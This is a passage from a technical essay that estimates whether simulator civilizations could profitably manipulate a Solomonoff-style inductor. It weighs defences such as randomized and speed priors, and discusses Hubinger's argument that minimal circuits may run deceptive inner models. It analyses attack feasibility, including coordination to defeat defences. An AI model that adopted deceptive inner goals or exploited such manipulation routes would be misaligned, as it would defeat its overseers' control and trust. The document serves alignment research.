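The attempt is worthwhile if the margin is positive. With a margin of 10 bits, the civilization would still break even if its costs were about a thousand times higher. The margin doesn't measure the danger to the inductor, which depends on the manipulators' share of the prediction, r/(1 + r). That share can be tiny even when the margin is large.

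### From the search to the return

The table is for a civilization with one star that needs only plausible histories. Its measure of the prize is in operations, which assumes that the civilization values computing in the inductor's universe as highly as computing in its own.

| Input | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Histories examined to find one suitable decision | 10^12 | Published guess (Xu, rarest case) |
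| Operations per history | 10^36 | Published estimate (Bostrom, upper end) |
| Cost of the search, C | 10^48 operations | Result |
| Civilization's budget | 3 × 10^58 operations | Published design (Bradbury), run for an illustrative billion years |
| Share of the budget | 3 × 10^−11 | Result |
| Excess log loss on the record | 0 bits | Illustrative |
| Manipulators' lead | 10 bits, so r is about 1,000 | Published guesses (Cohen's, adjusted for Christiano's arguments) |
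| Computing that the decision settles | 3 × 10^58 operations | Illustrative (one star) |
| Chance that the inductor acts on the prediction | 1/1,000 | Illustrative |
| Part of the influence left after sharing with rivals | 1/100 | Illustrative |
| Value of the decision after both discounts, V | 3 × 10^53 operations | Result |
| Margin | 28 bits | Result |

V/C is 3 × 10^5, or 18 bits, and the lead adds another 10. Copying the chosen history once more and transmitting it adds so little to C that the table omits it. The civilization uses 10^48 operations and expects to gain 3 × 10^53. The return is excellent, but the gain is only a hundred-thousandth of what the civilization already has at home.

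The table also leaves out one-off research, which could change the result. A weight ratio of 1,000 limits the civilization to about 1,000 fully controlled predictions. Each is worth 3 × 10^53 operations, so together they are worth 3 × 10^56 operations, or about 1% of the star's budget. Research that takes more than this would use more operations than the civilization gains. Christiano's billion billion years of effort would take about 3 × 10^67 operations, far more than this limit.

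### Exact replay and low weight

If the manipulators need an exact replay, C rises to 10^120 operations, which is 3 × 10^61 times the budget, and the margin falls to −211 bits. Sharing the replay among every decision in the inductor's universe doesn't help enough, because even 4.1 billion galaxies' worth of computing is only 10^79 operations.

Only a civilization in a vastly larger universe could run the replay. If it had 10^150 operations available, the replay would use 10^−30 of them. That would still not be worthwhile unless the civilization judges an expense by the share of its resources it uses. In that case, caring slightly about the inductor's universe could be enough to justify the replay.

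By Cohen's totals, the manipulators are 66 bits behind, or 51 after his revision. To make up for that, the prize has to be about 7 × 10^19 times the cost, or 2 × 10^15 times with the revised total. One star's computing is only 3 × 10^10 times the cost, even before the discounts, so the attempt fails on either figure.

However, a civilization considering whether to act should leave out the 20 bits for the decisions to imitate and to deviate, because r already assumes that it acts. The deficits become 46 and 31 bits, and the required factors 7 × 10^13 and 2 × 10^9. With the revised figure and no discounts, one star would be just enough. (The 10-bit lead in the table also includes 5 bits for the decision to deviate, so it is slightly cautious.)

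If the decision determines how the computing power of 4.1 billion galaxies is used, the margin is positive even with the full 66-bit deficit, at 20 bits after the discounts. But the manipulators' share of the prediction is then about one part in 7 × 10^19, and the model assumes that the benefit is proportional to that share, which is hard to believe at this scale.

### Which inputs change the result

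Each row below changes one input and keeps the others as they were in the first table.

| Change | Margin | Share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | +28 bits | 99.9% |
| Search takes 10^9 histories | +38 | 99.9% |
| Each history takes 10^33 operations | +38 | 99.9% |
| Each history contains only one predictor, for ten years | +63 | 99.9% |
| Budget is a million times larger | +28 | 99.9% |
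| Decision settles the computing of 4.1 billion galaxies | +96 | 99.9% |
| Inductor acts on one prediction in a million | +18 | 99.9% |
| Record contains 40 bits that the manipulators must guess and the intended model predicts | −12 | One in a billion |
| Cohen's revised total | −33 | 4 × 10^−16 |
| Cohen's first total | −48 | 10^−20 |
| One-off research takes 3 × 10^67 operations | −37 | 99.9% |
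| Exact replay | −211 | 99.9% |

The published ranges for the search and for simulating minds hardly affect the result, because each spans a factor of a thousand and C would have to be 300 million times larger to reverse it. If the civilization values all operations equally, the size of its budget determines only whether it has enough operations for the attempt and doesn't change the margin.

Errors about the record matter much more than errors about the computing. If the manipulators miss just 28 bits that the intended model predicts, such as the noise in 28 pixels at one bit each, they lose the whole margin. A mistake of a few bytes about the record therefore has the same effect as a mistake of more than eight orders of magnitude about the computing.

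The two rows about the record are connected, because the manipulators can either guess the missing bits or run an exact replay. Replaying lowers the margin by 239 bits, so guessing is better if fewer than 239 bits are missing. Either choice makes the attempt unprofitable here. The attempt stays profitable if the inductor's universe contains true randomness, or if the inductor can't tell an accurate history from a plausible one.

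The table omits two possibilities because no finite adjustment represents them. There may be no suitable inductor, or the loop in the survey may make C unlimited.

### Making the manipulators simulate more

An inductor could try to reverse the result by making manipulation take more computation. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* considers an Oracle that takes for granted that the people around it exist. Simulators could then no longer influence it by simulating only the Oracle and its observations. They would have to simulate those people too, which takes about 3 × 10^10 times as many operations and lowers the margin by 35 bits, from 63 to 28. The margin is still positive, which agrees with the post's conclusion that such an Oracle remains very exploitable.

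*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests a randomized prior, which would also make manipulation harder. Suppose the choice of version depends on k bits of history that no general theory can predict. The manipulators can run an exact replay to find out which version the inductor uses, or go ahead without knowing.

If the manipulators go ahead without knowing which universal machine is used, they lose up to about k bits of weight. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that if a program of ℓ bits makes one universal machine imitate another, the first machine's prior gives any data more than 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that the second's does. When the machines differ only in k random bits, ℓ is about k plus a constant, so switching machines can't change the manipulators' weight by much more than k bits.

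They also can't lose more than they gained by selecting inductors with a suitable version, which is 20 to 30 bits using Xu's frequencies. Cohen's estimates included that gain because he assumed, for the sake of argument, that they had free access to the right prior. Losing 30 bits would turn a 10-bit lead into a 20-bit deficit and reduce their share from 99.9% to about one in a million.

The manipulators' margin may not fall at all, though. Since they can't select inductors by version, they no longer have to search for the one civilization in a billion that uses a suitable version. They only need to find an important decision, which means searching about 1,000 histories instead of 10^12. The search takes 30 fewer bits, which cancels the loss of weight. Randomizing the prior can therefore protect the inductor while leaving the attempt worthwhile for a civilization that values even a one-in-a-million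 share in proportion to its size.

Coordination between civilizations, one of Xu's two caveats, could defeat the defence without any exact replay. Suppose each possible value of the k bits favours some civilization, and each civilization writes records containing the value that favours it. One of them would be right, and it wouldn't matter which one if they had all agreed to serve one another's aims.

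The inductor also needs a good set of machines to choose from. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) calls the choice of universal machine a big open question with no answer in sight. A random choice could favour the manipulators.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, choose the version that uses everything the reasoner already knows. They measure a program's length on a computer that can look up all the reasoner's existing information, so a program can use that information without containing it. They prove that another predictor can do better only to the extent that its code contains additional information about the data.

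This might work as a defence against manipulators, although it wasn't designed as one. They would have to reproduce or guess the stored data, and a terabyte contains up to 8 × 10^12 bits. The intended model could also use the stored data to locate the inductor. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* similarly suggests letting programs refer to the inductor's own source code using few bits. "Find the place where this code is running" would then be a short instruction. But the result of Ebtekar and colleagues limits only the total loss. Like the guarantee for the ordinary universal prior, it allows a serious error on one important prediction.

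### Penalizing slow programs

A speed prior gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define one in which a program of length ℓ that takes t steps to print the data has a weight of

2^(−ℓ) / t.

The program loses log₂ t bits because of its running time. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original 2002 version is equivalent to 2^(−2ℓ)/t up to a constant factor, so it also counts the program's length twice. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) explains the idea with a monkey at a keyboard. The monkey must type a time limit and then a program, and if the program hasn't finished by the limit, the output is blank.

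A program that takes 10^120 steps loses about 399 bits, far more than any lead in the published estimates. But the intended model also takes about 10^120 steps if it simulates the inductor's universe from the beginning, so the two losses cancel. Only the ratio of the running times affects the weight ratio. If simulating the manipulators' universe takes a million times as many steps, they lose 20 bits relative to the intended model.

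Under a speed prior, an attempt that uses only a small share of its home universe's resources is at a disadvantage, because the program has to simulate everything in that universe, including the computers doing something else. If the attempt uses 3 × 10^−11 of the civilization's computing, simulating all of that computing takes 3 × 10^10 times as many steps as simulating the attempt alone, a difference of 35 bits.

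The intended model could lose even more. If the inductor's universe obeys quantum mechanics and the prior uses an ordinary computer, exact simulation takes exponentially many steps, so the intended model loses bits roughly in proportion to the number of particles. Manipulators in a universe like the Game of Life don't have this problem. The choice of machine also matters more than it does for the ordinary universal prior. Filan and colleagues assume that one machine can simulate another with only polynomial overhead, but even squaring the number of steps means that a computation of 10^120 steps loses another 399 bits.

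A speed prior helps the inductor most if good shortcuts exist. A program that predicts the camera in 10^30 steps loses only 100 bits for its running time. It could be 299 bits longer than the intended model and still have the same weight. If such a program predicts well enough, it outweighs both the intended model and any program that has to simulate a whole universe to reach its manipulators.

Xu cautions that a universe with very fast inhabitants might still dominate. Suppose a small universe, in which the attempt to manipulate the prior takes nearly all the computing, can be simulated in only 10^48 steps. Its program loses 159 bits, 240 fewer than the intended model but 60 more than the shortcut.

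*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes how manipulators could also benefit from a shortcut. Instead of simulating the aliens, a program could reason abstractly about the probability that the Earth is one of their copies, and predict accordingly. Such a program could be short and fast. A commenter objected that it would still have to simulate the aliens to know what they wanted it to print. General reasoning might reveal which way they would push a decision, but probably not the exact text of a message they composed.

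The same post mentions a much harsher penalty. In a neural network that never reuses its parameters, every step of computation needs new parameters, so the length of the description grows with the number of steps. Paul Christiano thought such networks were probably benign. Simulating a universe for 10^120 steps would take something like 10^120 bits instead of 399, so neither the manipulators' universe nor the inductor's could be simulated.

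Filan and colleagues prove that their speed prior predicts well when an efficient program generates the data. If the data are deterministic and a program can print them in polynomial time, the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Suppose a 500-bit program takes n³ steps to print n bits. After 8 million bits, total log loss is at most 569 bits, compared with 500 under the universal prior. But the speed prior isn't practical, because the known method for computing it takes doubly exponential time. They also prove that no polynomial-time method can approximate it to a fixed relative accuracy.

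In a review beneath *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy says she expects the simulators' attack to work on speed priors and neural networks too. She argues that an AI is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, tries to explain its own observations, and can reason well enough about which civilizations exist and what they want. Simulators can make the AI's point of view easy to locate in their universe, so a hypothesis about them explains its observations.

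One reply to Kosoy proposed that the AI stop and ask for help whenever its motives conflict. She answered that the AI would never act if it stopped for every small conflict, but if it tolerated small conflicts it would follow the malign hypotheses, because they are astronomically more probable. If the manipulators have a 10-bit lead, the intended model holds 0.1% of the weight, so the AI would have to stop whenever programs with that little weight disagreed. With a 40-bit lead, it would have to stop whenever programs with a trillionth of the weight disagreed.

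### Fast programs that run slow ones

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, identified a different problem with preferring fast programs. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* considers a circuit (a network of logic gates without loops) that solves a set of tasks with the fewest possible gates. One might expect such a circuit not to scheme, since working out when to deceive takes extra computation.

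Hubinger answers that the best way to handle many varied tasks may be to learn. For example, if each task is to classify images using a different set of training data, the smallest circuit may search for a model that fits the set and then run it. Even the fastest search may find a simple model that is slower than necessary and uses the extra time to pursue goals of its own.

His proof combines all the tasks into one that begins by choosing a task at random. The smallest circuit for the combined task is the same as before, so if it ran a deceptive model on any of the original tasks, it also does so on the combined one. A commenter pointed out that the proof also works if we replace "deceptive" with any other property. The proof shows that two questions are equivalent, but the difficult part is still showing that the smallest circuit for some natural set of tasks would find a deceptive model.

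Another commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would learn at all, since storing the right answers, or good rules for reaching them, should be faster than searching. Hubinger replied that a table of answers grows with the number of problems, whereas a learning algorithm takes about the same time for each one. He gave the example of minimizing any convex function, where he would be surprised if anything beat gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill.

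Under this argument, a manipulating civilization still can't avoid the time penalty. A program's running time includes every step of any program it runs inside itself, so a simulation of 10^120 steps loses 399 bits however deeply it is nested. The inner program could instead be a much smaller optimizer that has its own aims but simulates no universe, or one that reasons abstractly about simulators.

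*getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews attempts to make a preference for speed carry over from the search to the programs it finds. It calls this the central problem and describes no solution. One proposal used tree-shaped circuits, but these were too limited to solve interesting problems.

There is a similar disagreement in the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. One commenter, who prefers a step limit, relies on the usual bound on total prediction error. Another replies that such a search might find a program that is a better inductor and also has goals, and offers perhaps $400 for an explanation of why the bound rules this out.

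### Common errors

Some estimates mistakenly add bits to joules or operations. Changing the units is a simple test for this error, because it should not alter the conclusion. At 10^−16 joules per operation, the 10^48 operations for the search in the first table become 10^32 joules, but V changes by the same factor, so the margin is still 28 bits. Under a speed prior, running time can be converted into bits, but it must be the running time of the whole program.

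Another easy mistake is to combine the small amount of computation needed to simulate a plausible history with the accuracy of simulating an exact one. For an ideal inductor in a deterministic universe, for example, it would be wrong to estimate 10^36 operations and no excess log loss. The figures for computation and log loss should always describe the same simulation.

A cost is fixed if the total stays the same when the number of targeted decisions doubles. If the total also doubles, the cost applies to each decision separately, as it does for a blind search. If a general theory takes 10^50 operations to develop and helps with a million decisions, it adds 10^44 operations to each. An estimate that adds the full 10^50 to each decision overstates the theory's share by a factor of a million. A calculation that spreads a fixed cost over a million decisions must also subtract about 20 bits from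 the manipulators' lead at each one.

Finally, repeated use can make a guess, such as one of Xu's frequencies or Cohen's bit counts, look like a measurement. Multiplying reputable inputs can still give an imprecise result. The share of the budget, 3 × 10^−11, comes from the upper ends of two ranges, and the lower ends give 3 × 10^−17. Anyone quoting the higher figure should check whether the person who proposed each input measured it, calculated it or guessed.
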